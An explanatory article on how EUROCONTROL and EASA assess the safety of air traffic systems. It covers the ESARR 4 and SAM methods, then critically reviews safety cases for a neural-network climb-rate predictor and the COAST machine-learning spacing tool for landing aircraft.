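# How EUROCONTROL assesses the safety of machine learning in air traffic management

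## Before 2019: safety assessment for conventional air traffic systems

EUROCONTROL, the European Organisation for the Safety of Air Navigation, is an intergovernmental body based in Brussels. European states founded it by treaty in 1960 to cooperate on air traffic management (ATM), the services that keep aircraft separated and match traffic to the capacity of airspace and airports. It is also Europe's Network Manager, which means it collects flight plans from across the continent, checks them, passes them to the control centres along each route, and compares expected traffic with the capacity of every sector and airport. When expected traffic exceeds a sector's capacity, the Network Manager delays flights on the ground or offers them another route. Air traffic control providers separate aircraft in the air. Most are national organisations, though EUROCONTROL runs one control centre itself,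 at Maastricht.

EUROCONTROL writes safety methods, as well as safety cases for its own services. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. EUROCONTROL does not approve changes to a provider's functional system (the people, procedures and equipment that together deliver a service). The provider assesses the safety of the change and is responsible for the assessment. A national authority oversees most providers, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) oversees the Network Manager and providers of pan-European services.

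### ESARR 4 and the Safety Assessment Methodology

The duty to assess changes in a uniform way came from ESARR 4, a EUROCONTROL rule titled "Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM". EUROCONTROL's governing commission approved it in April 2001 and it bound member states from April 2004, according to EUROCONTROL's *Assessment of the EATM 'Air Navigation System Safety Assessment Methodology'* (2009). Under ESARR 4, a provider must identify hazards, assess the risk and mitigate it for any change to the parts of the ATM system it manages, from first planning to decommissioning. The rule's one numerical limit, reproduced in EUROCONTROL's *ESARR4 Compliance Matrix*, is that ATM may directly contribute to at most 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour, or about one in 65 million flight hours.

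ESARR 4 does not specify how a provider should do all this. EUROCONTROL's Safety Assessment Methodology (SAM) provides a method, and *SAM Toolkit*, the online index to its documents, describes it as a means of compliance with ESARR 4. Work on SAM began before the rule existed. The edition history in EUROCONTROL's *Air Navigation System Safety Assessment Methodology* (2006) starts with a draft of March 1996, adapted from the standards for certifying aircraft systems. EUROCONTROL released the first of SAM's three steps in April 2000, a year before ESARR 4, and the full set in April 2004, the month the rule became binding.

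An expert panel then compared the two texts and concluded in 2009 that SAM met the mandatory provisions, but EUROCONTROL also recorded that the guidance on the first step was much more detailed than on the other two. SAM was never compulsory. Kosovo's Civil Aviation Authority (CAAK), for instance, treats it as one of several acceptable means of compliance in its *Guidance material for the application of SAM* (2016).

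### The three steps, worked on corrupted flight data

SAM has three steps. In the Functional Hazard Assessment, analysts ask how safe the system needs to be. In the Preliminary System Safety Assessment, they ask whether the proposed design can be that safe. In the System Safety Assessment, they ask whether the system as built meets that level of safety.

**Functional Hazard Assessment.** In SAM, a hazard appears at the boundary of the system under assessment and results from failures inside the system or events outside it. Analysts look for hazards by checking each function against a list of failure words (lost, late, misdirected, corrupted) and by brainstorming with controllers and pilots who had no part in the design. They brainstorm because some hazards don't involve a failed function. EUROCONTROL's *Functional Hazard Assessment* (2015) includes a study of taxiing aircraft crossing an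 active runway, for which brainstorming and database searches produced about 100 hazards. In one, a pilot notices that the waiting time for wake turbulence has ended and takes off without clearance.

SAM's example of corrupted flight data concerns the messages that neighbouring control centres exchange about each flight over a link called On-Line Data Interchange. The sending centre transmits a first notice about 30 minutes before the aircraft reaches the handover point and a coordination message about 10 minutes before, and the receiving centre's computer acknowledges them. If a message arrives visibly garbled, the computer doesn't acknowledge it and the sending controller phones the receiving centre, which adds a little work. If the corrupted data looks plausible, nobody notices, so the receiving centre works from false data and the aircraft enters its sector without valid coordination.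 EUROCONTROL's *Examples of Functional Hazard Assessment* rates the detected corruption as severity class 4 and the undetected corruption as class 2.

The severity classes run from 1 (accidents) to 5 (no immediate effect on safety). Analysts choose a class by considering how the hazard affects the service and the workload of controllers and crews, how many aircraft it affects and for how long, and the chances of noticing it and recovering. EUROCONTROL's *Severity Classification Scheme* warns that it is an aid to subjective judgement and "not a rigid tool".

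Next the analysts need a tolerable rate. SAM attaches a safety target, a maximum frequency per flight hour, to the effects in each class. The European figure for class 1 comes from ESARR 4. National regulators tighten it by a factor of at least 1.55, and providers then tighten all the national figures by at least another 10:

| Severity class | Effect | European target | National target | Provider's target |
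|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accident | 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 | Serious incident | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | Major incident | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | Significant incident | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |

The figures for classes 2 to 4 come from ED-125, an industry standard, and are based on data and expert judgement. The 2009 panel postponed its verdict on ED-125.

These targets apply to effects, and a hazard does not always lead to its worst effect. The safety objective, which is the maximum acceptable frequency of the hazard itself, therefore divides each target by the probability that the hazard produces that effect, and takes the lowest result:

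$$SO = \min_n \left( \frac{ST_{m(n)}}{Pe_n} \right)$$

Here *Pe*ₙ is the probability that the hazard leads to effect *n*, and *ST* is the target for that effect's severity class, *m*.

SAM's example gives only severity classes, so the probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose one undetected corruption in ten leads to a serious incident and one in a thousand to an accident. Dividing each target by its probability gives 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁵ for the serious incident and 10⁻⁹ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ for the accident. The lower result applies, so undetected corruption may occur at most once in a million flight hours. Detected corruption may occur once in a thousand flight hours, even if every case leads to a class 4 incident. SAM also requires analysts to allow for the number of hazards sharing a target. If ten hazards shared it, the stricter objective would fall to 10⁻⁷.

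**Preliminary System Safety Assessment.** The analysts divide the safety objective into safety requirements for the parts of the design. CAAK's *SAM* (2015), a reprint of EUROCONTROL's text for this step, ranks eliminating the hazard first, making it rarer second, and limiting its harm third. For the data link, the natural requirement is a validity check at the receiving end. If the check misses one corrupted message in a hundred, the link may corrupt messages at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per flight hour and still keep undetected corruption at 10⁻⁶. Nearly all the corruption is then detected, at a rate well below the 10⁻³ limit for detected corruption. The telephone procedure also becomes a requirement, because the milder severity class depends on someone making the call.

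Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the check and the link fail independently. If the same faulty software both garbles the message and checks it, the factor of a hundred no longer applies. SAM has a separate analysis for such common causes, which must be more thorough for stricter objectives.

In the **System Safety Assessment**, the provider collects evidence that each part meets its requirements, that the whole system meets its objectives, and that the assumptions were right. For the data link, the provider would feed corrupted messages to the check and count how many it misses, rehearse the telephone procedure, and log every reported corruption once the link is in service. ESARR 4 requires verification before the change, during the transition into service, throughout operational life and during the transition to decommissioning.

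### Grading software by assurance level

Fowler (2008) points out in the EUROCONTROL training slides *Safety Assurance in the Safety Lifecycle* that testing alone can hardly demonstrate very low failure rates. Software tests cover only some of the possible inputs, and the rule of thumb for hardware is to test for ten times the mean time between failures. For a component that may fail once in a million hours, that is ten million hours, or more than 1,100 years on a single machine.

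Software raises a further difficulty because it does not wear out as a relay does. Engineers can estimate how often a relay will wear out from the records of other relays, but software fails because of a mistake in the specification, design or code that was there from the first day. SAM therefore grades how rigorously the software was developed, using a software assurance level (SWAL). CAAK describes the purpose of the SWAL as confidence that the developers worked "in a sufficiently disciplined manner" to limit errors that could affect safety.

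To find the level, analysts take each possible effect of a software failure and estimate how likely the failure is to lead that far. This likelihood is the product of two probabilities: that the failure causes the hazard, and that the hazard causes the effect. Fowler gives the grid, in which level 1 is the strictest:

| Likelihood that a failure leads to the effect | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
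|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very possible | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Very unlikely | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Extremely unlikely | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The software must meet the strictest level that any effect produces. On the data link, if no safeguard could stop a software fault from causing a serious incident, the likelihood would be "very possible" and the message software would need level 2. An independent check at the receiving end makes a rating of "possible" easier to justify, and the software can then drop to level 3. Safeguards elsewhere in the design thus make the software cheaper to develop.

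Two annexes to SAM originally set out what a developer must do at each level. In 2009 they were replaced by ED-153, a standard from the European aviation standards body EUROCAE. According to GlobalSpec's summary, ED-153 contains a process for allocating levels and a list of objectives for each. Reviewers using the checklist in EUROCONTROL's *PSSA* confirm that every safety requirement traces up to a safety objective and across to a part of the system. Software developers extend this traceability from written requirements to design, from design to code, and from code to the tests that exercise it, and they treat code with no requirement, or a requirement with no test, as suspect.

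This argument has a gap because nobody can convert level 3 into a failure rate. Fowler calls the result indirect evidence. EUROCONTROL concedes that probabilities are hard to calculate for safeguards that rely on people or software. The one-in-a-hundred miss rate in the example is one of these probabilities, since engineers can measure it only for the kinds of corruption they thought to inject.

The provider's assessment determines the assurance level it needs, but the manufacturer has usually built the product already. EASA's *Development Assurance for Software or Hardware* explains that, under current European rules, the manufacturer declares a level based on what it thinks providers will expect, EASA attests the equipment to that level, and the provider must choose equipment that fits its own assessment.

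### Working as designed and still unsafe

SAM concentrates on the effects of failures, so it can miss a system that works as designed but does too little to improve safety. For example, a conflict alert designed to sound five seconds before a collision would pass many failure analyses, even though the warning would come too late.

EUROCONTROL extended the method in *Safety Assessment Made Easier*, which combines two lines of argument. According to SKYbrary's *EUROCONTROL Safety Assessment Methodology (SAM)* (2025), the success approach seeks to show that an ATM system is acceptably safe when nothing fails, and the failure approach seeks to show that it remains so on the infrequent occasions when something does. Flying carries risks even without air traffic control, because aircraft can collide in mid-air, hit the ground or run into each other's wake. ATM exists to reduce those risks, so analysts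 must first assess how much a new system reduces them when it works, both in normal traffic and in abnormal conditions such as storms or a failure in a neighbouring system. They then add the risk created by the new system's own failures.

SESAR, the European ATM research programme, built its safety reference material, the method its projects follow, around these two approaches and has since expanded it. Projects judge both approaches against safety criteria, which they set at the start to define "acceptably safe". Fowler sorts such criteria into absolute (a number, such as 5 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per flight hour for the vertical spacing of high-altitude traffic), relative (risk no higher than today) and reductive (risk as low as reasonably practicable). He also remarks that the ESARR 4 figure is really a relative criterion, though it looks absolute, because it was derived from a policy that risk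 should not increase as traffic grows.

The success approach matters more for machine learning than it may seem to here. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data, not from written rules. It can give a wrong answer even when its software has no fault. Such an error is part of the component's normal operation, so an analyst who looks only for failures may miss it.

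### Regulation (EU) 2017/373

The legal duty has since moved from ESARR 4 into European Union law. The current text is Regulation (EU) 2017/373, which the Commission adopted in March 2017 and has applied since January 2020. SKYbrary still describes SAM as relevant for assessing and mitigating risk, despite these rule changes.

The Regulation separates two kinds of provider. An air traffic services provider, which deals with aircraft directly, must make a safety assessment before it changes its functional system. It must identify the hazards, set and justify safety criteria, analyse and evaluate the risk, verify the result, and specify what it will monitor afterwards to show that the change stays safe. The criteria may be numerical levels of risk or a comparison with the existing system.

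Other providers, such as suppliers of navigation signals or weather data, make a safety support assessment. They must show that the service will behave, and continue to behave, only as specified in the specified context. They are not required to calculate the risk to aircraft because they rarely know what a controller will do with their data. In the flight data example, a supplier would state how often its data may be wrong and whether it flags the errors. The control centre would then use those figures in its own safety assessment. The Network Manager, which does not separate aircraft, is in this second group.

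Both kinds of provider must notify their authority of a planned change. The authority decides, based on risk, whether to review the argument. If it reviews the argument, the change may not enter service without its approval.

### Terms from machine learning

None of these methods forbids a learned component. The program that runs a model can be traced from requirement to code to test in the usual way, but the model's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers set by training, and engineers cannot trace any one of these to a requirement. EASA later addressed this gap with learning assurance, which relies on planned evidence about data, training and testing instead.

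A *trained model* is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, or parameters. To train one that predicts landing times, engineers give a computer records of past flights, called the *training data*. The computer predicts each flight's landing time, compares it with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this process many times.

*Test data* are records that the engineers keep out of training and use afterwards to measure the error. The separation has to be strict because a model can do well on flights it was trained on by memorising them. Test data give an estimate of *generalisation*, the ability to do well on inputs that were not in the training data. The estimate holds only as far as future flights resemble the test flights, so a model with excellent results on summer test data may do badly in snow.

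For that reason engineers also write down an *operational design domain*, the range of airports, aircraft types, traffic and weather in which a learned component is meant to work. It needs to cover combinations of these conditions as well as each one separately, because a model's training data may include many heavy aircraft and many strong winds but hardly any heavy aircraft in strong winds.

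## 2019 to 2021: the first safety case for a learned component

In EUROCONTROL's *The FLY AI Report* (2020), senior figures in European aviation called on the industry to adopt AI faster, to relieve crowded airspace and improve punctuality. As EASA prepared its first guidance on machine learning, EUROCONTROL contributed examples. Its *Stepping stones towards a safe AI in aviation* (2021) lists five proposed use cases: forecasting traffic ahead of the day of operation, detecting network congestion, resolving it, spacing aircraft by time, and predicting how fast aircraft climb and descend.

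*Use of AI in Climb and Descent Calculation* (Krastev, 2021) assesses the climb and descent predictor under Regulation (EU) 2017/373. It is a safety support case, the written record of the Network Manager's safety support assessment. Work on it began in November 2019, and edition 1.0, dated February 2021, is still a draft.

### Replacing a performance table with a neural network

The Network Manager uses a program called Curtain to predict a four-dimensional trajectory for every flight, meaning its position and altitude at each moment. Curtain takes climb and descent rates from BADA, EUROCONTROL's database of aircraft performance, whose figures are static. A full aircraft climbs more slowly than a half-empty one of the same type, but the Network Manager cannot tell a few hours before departure how heavy the aircraft will be.

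In a hypothetical example, Curtain predicts that an aircraft will climb 30,000 feet at 2,000 feet per minute. If the aircraft climbs at 1,600 feet per minute instead, it reaches its cruising altitude nearly four minutes late and may pass beneath a sector it was expected to enter.

The Network Manager's lab therefore trained a neural network on past flights to estimate the rates. A neural network is a model made of layers of simple calculations with adjustable weights, and it can use indirect clues. For example, a longer flight needs more fuel, so the destination gives some indication of the aircraft's mass.

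Flight planning, flow management, and the assignment of the transponder codes that radar uses to identify each aircraft all depend on Curtain's trajectories. EASA, which uses the project as a worked example in its concept paper on machine learning, reports a load of roughly 300 million trajectory calculations on a day with 30,000 flights. Staff can check whether an individual trajectory looks realistic, but they cannot check them all.

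### Six degraded modes, none of them new

The assessment team listed the ways in which the new module or the modified Curtain could fail. It then traced each failure to a degraded mode, a defined state of reduced service. It found six, all of which the Network Manager's existing specifications already covered:

| Service | Wrong output | Loss of service |
|---|---|---|
| Flight planning | Incorrect or partial flight plan data | Total interruption of flight plan processing |
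| Flow management | Incorrect traffic demand or balancing | Total interruption of the flow management system |
| Code assignment | Incorrect transponder code | Total interruption of code assignment |

The Network Manager defines degraded modes by what its users receive, so almost any internal fault ends up as wrong output or no output. A neural network could hardly have added a third kind, so the absence of a new mode offers limited reassurance. The neural network could change how often wrong output occurs and which flights it affects, but Krastev gives no rates for either.

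The two columns also don't suit a learned component well. Krastev classifies a failure as a problem of integrity (wrong output) if it affects one or a few trajectories, and of availability (loss of service) if it affects several, many or all. This works for a server crash, but not for a model that slightly overestimates the climb of one aircraft type on hot days, which could distort hundreds of trajectories while every service kept running.

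### The 18 requirements

Thirteen of the requirements came from the failure analysis and five from an analysis of normal operation. Nine of the 18 would suit almost any new software module. Developers must test the module, test TensorFlow (the software library that runs the network), run load tests, time each prediction and raise an alarm if one takes too long, and monitor memory, disk and processor use. The module must have a defined interface and handle 100 requests per second, and Curtain must be able to process the answers. The software must meet SWAL 4, the least strict assurance level, as the flight planning and flow management systems do.

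That level keeps the project within EASA's current limits. For supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples with known answers, EASA will initially accept only components at levels 3 and 4. It also rules out lowering the level of any item inside a learned component, although safeguards can justify doing so in conventional software.

The other nine requirements exist because the module learns. Six concern wrong predictions. The module must return an error code when it can detect its own mistake, and Curtain must have separate means of detecting mistakes. Curtain must check each prediction against set criteria, and developers must run a dedicated test to refine the threshold. If a prediction fails, Curtain must follow rules for switching to another calculation, such as the old BADA tables. The remaining three concern the model itself. Developers must apply learning assurance, use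 recognised technology such as a deep neural network, and evaluate the model on real flight plans before it enters operation.

The check in Curtain matters most, since a model that makes a wrong prediction with high confidence will not return an error code. But Krastev leaves the criteria open, and they are hard to choose. A limit based on what aircraft can physically do would catch a climb of 20,000 feet per minute but miss a prediction of 2,000 when the correct rate was 1,600. If Curtain rejected rates that differed much from BADA's, a tight limit would discard the corrections the model is meant to make, while a loose one would let errors through.

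### Weak points in the argument

Krastev's main requirement for normal operation is that the learned rates "shall, in general, improve the accuracy" of trajectories compared with BADA, but it sets no numerical threshold. Krastev explains that nobody can credibly estimate the improvement before an operational evaluation, because controllers' instructions, airline procedures, take-off mass and unexpected weather all affect the climb. That is a fair reason not to forecast the size of the gain, but the team could still have set a minimum, or a limit on how many flights may get a worse prediction than before. An average can improve while a small group of flights gets much worse. EUROCONTROL's later work on aircraft spacing did set numerical error limits.

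Assumption A-02, that consecutive wrong predictions for different flights cannot occur "by design", is harder to defend. If one prediction in a hundred were wrong and the errors were random, two wrong predictions would still occur in a row about three times a day, given 30,000 flights a day. Real errors would cluster more than random ones because the model uses the same weights for every flight. If it misjudges departures from a particular airport in a strong wind, it will probably misjudge the next departure too.

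Krastev's justification is that development and integration testing will reveal such runs of errors, and that developers will then improve the model. Those tests had not yet been run, and even a good result would support only the claim that such runs are "rare", not that they "cannot occur".

In A-01, Krastev assumes that exhausting the memory, disk and processors would affect the module, Curtain and other critical processes, because they all share these resources. This weakens the case for the BADA calculation as a fall-back. Krastev credits it with mitigating all six degraded modes, including the three total interruptions, but a module that used up the memory could disable it too. Only the load tests and resource monitoring address that case.

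According to EASA's description of the software, the model runs inside the same process as the trajectory calculation because a network call would take too long, and a failure of that process brings down the flow management system.

The third assumption, A-03, has better support. Krastev argues that the fall-back cannot fail for all flights because it has worked in operation for years. That record covers the old calculation but not the new rules for when Curtain should use it.

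Once the module is in service, the Network Manager would count reported cases of incorrect output over 12 months and measure how long staff took to correct them. It would also count the interruptions and hours of lost service caused by trajectory errors above a "defined" threshold, but Krastev does not give its value. People are unlikely to report a slightly wrong climb rate. The Network Manager receives about five million position reports on a normal day and could automatically compare predicted climbs with real ones, but none of the monitoring criteria requires this.

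Finally, the table meant to show how the team had met each of the 18 requirements contains only a placeholder. Krastev says the evidence would follow in a future software release if the Network Manager decided to implement the module. That order of work is reasonable for a research project, but it means the document could not have justified putting the module into service. Krastev's verdict of "valid and complete" can apply only to the analysis and the list of requirements.

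It is unclear whether the module entered service. According to EASA, developers adapted Curtain, delivered the software library to the flow management system and replayed past days of traffic with it. EUROCONTROL does not appear to have published evidence that live flights depended on the module.

### Learning assurance, step by step

When Krastev required learning assurance in February 2021, EASA had not yet published guidance on how to carry it out. EASA published the first issue of its concept paper that December and the second in March 2024. AIN (2024) reported that the second issue refined the guidance for systems that assist people and extended it to systems that work more closely with them. The steps below follow the second issue, though its account of climb and descent still addresses the objectives of the first. EASA has since proposed formal specifications.

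EASA defines learning assurance as planned, systematic actions to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements, generalise to new inputs and withstand adverse conditions. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements through design to code and back up through tests at each level. EASA turns the V into a W by adding steps for data and training in the middle.

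Developers first describe the operational design domain, then write data quality requirements. These cover accuracy, resolution, origin, relevance, label quality, protection against corruption, coverage of the domain, and separation between data sets.

**Collection and labelling.** For climb and descent, the team used flight data from January 2018 to September 2020 and weather data from the UK Met Office. They calculated the labels, which are the correct answers the model should learn to give, from successive points on each flown profile and smoothed out the noise with a moving average.

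When cleaning the data, the team also removed "yo-yo" flights, which climb and descend several times, because they made the model worse. Such flights will still occur in operation, and a test set without them cannot be used to check how the model handles them. The team discarded climb rates above 1,000 feet per minute as physically unrealistic. That figure must be a mistake, since airliners routinely climb faster and the filter removed only about 0.1% of 400 million samples.

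A data set is complete if it covers the whole operational design domain, and representative if it also has the domain's conditions in the right proportions. To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the domain into cells, such as one aircraft type in one band of altitude and wind, and counting the records in each. To check representativeness, it suggests statistical tests that compare distributions.

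EASA's account of climb and descent includes no check of the data's completeness or representativeness. Completeness is inferred from the three years of data and the archive's thousands of daily users, and representativeness from the archive's coverage of European airspace. Neither inference rules out gaps in the data for rare combinations of conditions.

The developers used separate data sets to train the model, to choose between versions of it (validation) and to test it. They drew 5% of about 370 million samples at random for testing, and 20% of the rest for validation. EASA gives the size of the test set as 25 million samples, although 5% of 370 million is 18.5 million.

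The random draw is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Each flight produces many samples at different altitudes, and EASA does not specify whether the team kept all the samples from a flight together. If it did not, it may have trained the model on one part of a climb and tested it on the next. The team also chose its loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, partly because it gave the best results on the test set. It should have used the validation set to make that choice. EASA warns that changing a model after testing may invalidate the test data, though it may accept some overlap between data sets in low-criticality applications.

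Developers record the model's structure, settings and how training progressed, so that others can reproduce it. The team compared about 40 candidate inputs and chose ten, including the airline, aircraft type, airport coordinates and day of the year. The network had six hidden layers.

Another of the ten inputs was the climb rate from the originally filed profile, which apparently comes from the BADA-based method. If so, the model partly corrects BADA rather than fully replacing it, and a wrong BADA entry could cause errors in both the model and its fall-back.

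**Verification.** Developers measure the error on the test set, then check that small changes in the input do not cause large changes in the output and that the model copes with extreme and unfamiliar cases. EASA also wants a *generalisation bound*, a limit on how much worse the model may do in operation than in training. One classical bound is

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(2n/d) + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

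Here *G* is the gap between the two error rates, *n* is the number of training records, *d* measures how complicated a pattern the model can fit, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With ten records for each unit of *d*, the bound allows an error rate about 55 percentage points higher than in training. Reducing this to one point takes more than 120,000 records per unit. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks, and suggests deriving one from a large test set instead. It reports no bound for climb and descent.

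It does report that the model's predictions lay closer to the real climb rates than BADA's did. The team also replayed three days of 2020 traffic, using a network-level measure that EASA does not define:

| Day replayed | Within the period of the training data? | Average improvement | Improvement in the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2020 | Yes | 5.54% | 10.71% |
| 10 August 2020 | Yes | 6.06% | 10.98% |
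| 18 December 2020 | No | 4.60% | 8.48% |

Only the December replay tested the model on a later period. The improvement persisted but was smaller than in the other replays. One day is too little to prove that the model's performance had declined over time, since traffic and weather also differed, but December is the best guide to future performance.

EASA said that robustness "remains to be investigated". The planned tests included unknown airports and aircraft types. These tests matter because the software can replace an invalid input with an acceptable value. The model might then return a plausible climb rate for an aircraft type that was not in its training data.

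### What has no counterpart in conventional software assurance

Much of the W is already standard in aviation software development. Developers write requirements, control versions, test against the requirements and check that the program works on its final hardware. Converting a trained model into an operational program also resembles ordinary software development, although developers must confirm that the conversion has not changed the model's outputs. For data quality requirements, EASA starts from an existing standard for aeronautical data.

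The new steps treat data as part of the design. Developers of conventional software do not have to label examples, show that a data set represents future traffic, keep test records out of training, or bound the gap between training and operation. They also do not have to check whether a slightly different data set would have produced a different program.

Engineers cannot trace a neural network's weights back to requirements, so they trace each data set back to its source through every cleaning step. Conventional testing checks for code that no test has run, which reveals little about a neural network because almost any input runs nearly all of its code. EASA instead asks developers to cover the operational design domain, including every pair of its parameters, such as aircraft type and wind. Combinations of three or more conditions can still go untested.

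## 2021 to 2022: error limits and fall-back rules for tools that space aircraft

EUROCONTROL's second worked example concerns aircraft minutes from landing. A wrong climb rate mostly distorts a traffic forecast, but a wrong prediction on final approach, the straight stretch before the runway, can put one aircraft too close behind another. A provider that introduces a tool to make these predictions must therefore assess the risk to aircraft, and the developers set numerical limits on the tool's error.

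### Spacing landing aircraft by time

Every aircraft in flight leaves a wake, a pair of rotating vortices that can roll the aircraft behind it. Controllers therefore keep a minimum distance between landing aircraft, which depends on the types or sizes of both. But the vortices drift and fade, and a headwind makes the same distance take longer to fly. In an example from EUROCONTROL, an aircraft covers 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) in 122 seconds in light wind and in 141 seconds in a strong headwind, so fewer aircraft can land in the same period when the headwind is strong.

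Time-based separation keeps the time constant and reduces the distance, to 4.6 nautical miles in the same example. An aircraft flying at the speed implied by the 141 seconds would cover only about 4.3 nautical miles in 122 seconds, so the example probably includes a margin or assumes a different wind.

Controllers cannot work out a new distance for every pair in their heads, so a tool draws two marks behind the leading aircraft on the radar screen. The *final target distance* shows how far back the follower must be when the leader crosses the start of the runway. The *initial target distance* is further back because the follower closes in once the leader slows down. Final approach speeds range from under 100 knots to over 160, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution PJ.02-01-04 SPR-INTEROP/OSED for V3* (2022), a safety assessment of arrival tools by EUROCONTROL and the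 British provider NATS. Controllers still give every instruction and may leave more room than the marks show.

To place the marks, the tool must predict how each aircraft will fly its last few miles. EUROCONTROL's COAST (Calibration of Optimised Approach Spacing Tool) service trains models for this on an airport's own radar, flight and weather records. EUROCONTROL's slides from 2021 show three learned parts: the trajectory models and, for each mark, a set of buffer models that add a safety margin. Written rules determine whether the tool uses the models or a fall-back.

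Written rules also limit what the models can do. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the concept paper that covers the climb and descent project, lists these rules. The tool computes a distance for every rule that applies to a pair (wake, radar separation, time for the leader to clear the runway) and displays the largest. Whatever a model predicts, the mark cannot be closer to the leader than the minimum radar separation, typically 3 nautical miles but sometimes 2.5.

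### A prediction, a buffer and a test of where to trust them

*A Framework to Use Machine Learning and Provide Assurance* (De Petris, De Visscher and colleagues, 2022) presents the design behind COAST as a general framework for machine learning components that must keep to a fixed error rate.

The tool starts with a predictor, *f*(*x*), which estimates the expected value of some quantity from inputs *x* such as aircraft type, airline and wind. Even an accurate average is not safe on its own, because the true value, *y*, will be higher for roughly half of all flights. A second model therefore adds a buffer, *b*(*x*). The tool errs on the unsafe side whenever *f*(*x*) + *b*(*x*) < *y*.

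Developers train the buffer on past differences between the true requirement, *y*, and the prediction, *f*(*x*). With a target error rate of 2%, the buffer estimates the 0.98 quantile, the value that 98% of those differences did not exceed. If the predictor gives 4.2 nautical miles for a pair of aircraft, and the true requirement was at most 0.3 higher than predicted in 98% of similar cases, the mark goes at 4.5. The buffer varies with the inputs because a single margin would be wastefully large for predictable flights and too small for erratic ones.

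Coverage functions then decide where the tool may use the two models:

$$cv_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P\big(f(x)+b(x) < y \mid x \in X_i\big) < \alpha \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *α* is the target error rate and *X*ᵢ is a group of flights, such as all landings on one runway or by one aircraft type. COAST checks groups defined by runway, surface wind, aircraft type and airline, and by one combination of wake categories and headwind. According to EASA, the measured error rate must be below the target and so must the upper end of its confidence interval, give or take a small tolerance.

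If any check fails, the tool uses the fall-back. The fall-back takes the average airspeed for the aircraft type in that headwind band, or the worst-case behaviour of the wake category if the type is too rare for an average, and adds a large buffer.

In this way, the data define much of the operational design domain (ODD). Experts still choose which features to check and what range of inputs to accept, but the domain includes a condition only if data from past landings show that the models stay within their error limit under that condition.

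### How many landings it takes

The confidence requirement is hard to meet for rare aircraft types, as a simple calculation illustrates (it is not from De Petris and colleagues). Suppose the target is 2%, and the tool makes no errors on *n* independent landings by one aircraft type. If the true error rate were 2%, the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls to about 0.05 at *n* = 149. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2% therefore takes 149 landings with no errors, or 236 with one error.

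An aircraft type that lands twice a week needs almost a year and a half to supply 149 landings, and nearly six years if developers divide its landings equally among four data sets. COAST's strictest limit, 1%, requires 299 landings. Landings on the same windy afternoon are not fully independent, so the real numbers are higher, and rare types therefore use the fall-back rules.

Thirty landings are too few to show that either the trained models or the fall-back keeps to 2%, so for rare aircraft types the fall-back's safety depends on the caution built into it. COAST derives both the models and the fall-back from the same training data, so a systematic error in the radar or weather records could affect both, although De Petris and colleagues call them completely independent.

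De Petris and colleagues call for four separate data sets: one to train the predictor, one to train the buffer, one for the coverage functions and the fall-back, and one to test the whole chain. The predictor and buffer need separate sets because a predictor that has partly memorised its training flights makes unusually small errors on them, and a buffer fitted to those errors would be too small. COAST used three sets, with one shared between the predictor and buffer, which the framework allows when data are scarce. The coverage functions use fresh data, so they should detect buffers that are too small, but they then send more flights to the fall-back. Sharing a set therefore mainly reduces runway capacity, as long as each group has enough landings to reveal the problem.

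A more serious weakness is that COAST checks most features one at a time. De Petris and colleagues concede that this treats the features as independent, which is usually unrealistic. In their example, errors on an airline's rare aircraft type disqualify the whole airline, including its common type, which the models predict well. That wastes capacity, but the checks can also miss a combination with a high error rate. For example, the tool might err on 10 of an airline's 50 landings with type B, but never on the airline's 950 other landings or on 950 landings of type B by other airlines. The airline and the type would each have an error rate of 1% and pass a 2% limit, even with the confidence requirement, although the error rate for the airline's type B landings is 20%.

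Checking combinations would expose such a case, but each group would contain fewer landings, and more groups would fail for lack of data. *Verifiable ODD Coverage in AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes a method for showing that an ODD is covered and applies it to VerticalCAS, an airborne collision avoidance system. Such a method can identify the combinations that lack evidence, but the airport still has to wait for more landings to supply it.

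### Tests on real and artificial landings

Developers test COAST by checking the marks it produces, which reflect the combined errors of all its models. They first compute marks for landings that no earlier step has used, then check whether the marks meet the error limits, both overall and for each type of aircraft pair and wind. Without the separate checks, good results in a common, easy case could hide a rare case that always fails.

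Developers then create artificial inputs, including very rare conditions, and compare the marks with those of a simple analytical model that uses only aircraft type and wind. The learned marks should be tighter than the simple model's in common conditions and more conservative in rare ones. Developers also retrain the models on slightly altered data to check whether the marks move much, and test them on inputs at the edge of the ODD or absent from the training data.

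EASA lists comparison with a physics-based model as a safety requirement and says the results must be "in line". It gives no pass mark, only a note that the real criteria should be defined. Until someone defines them, a reviewer has no agreed basis for failing the tool on this test.

De Petris and colleagues describe two further uses of the framework, both tested only on real local data. One is a countdown timer that shows the tower controller when to clear the next departure. *Machine Learning Supporting Enhanced Optimized Spacing Delivery between Consecutive Departing Aircraft* assesses it with data from Zurich. The other shortens the separation between arrivals when a wake is likely to clear quickly, and was built with data from Paris Charles de Gaulle.

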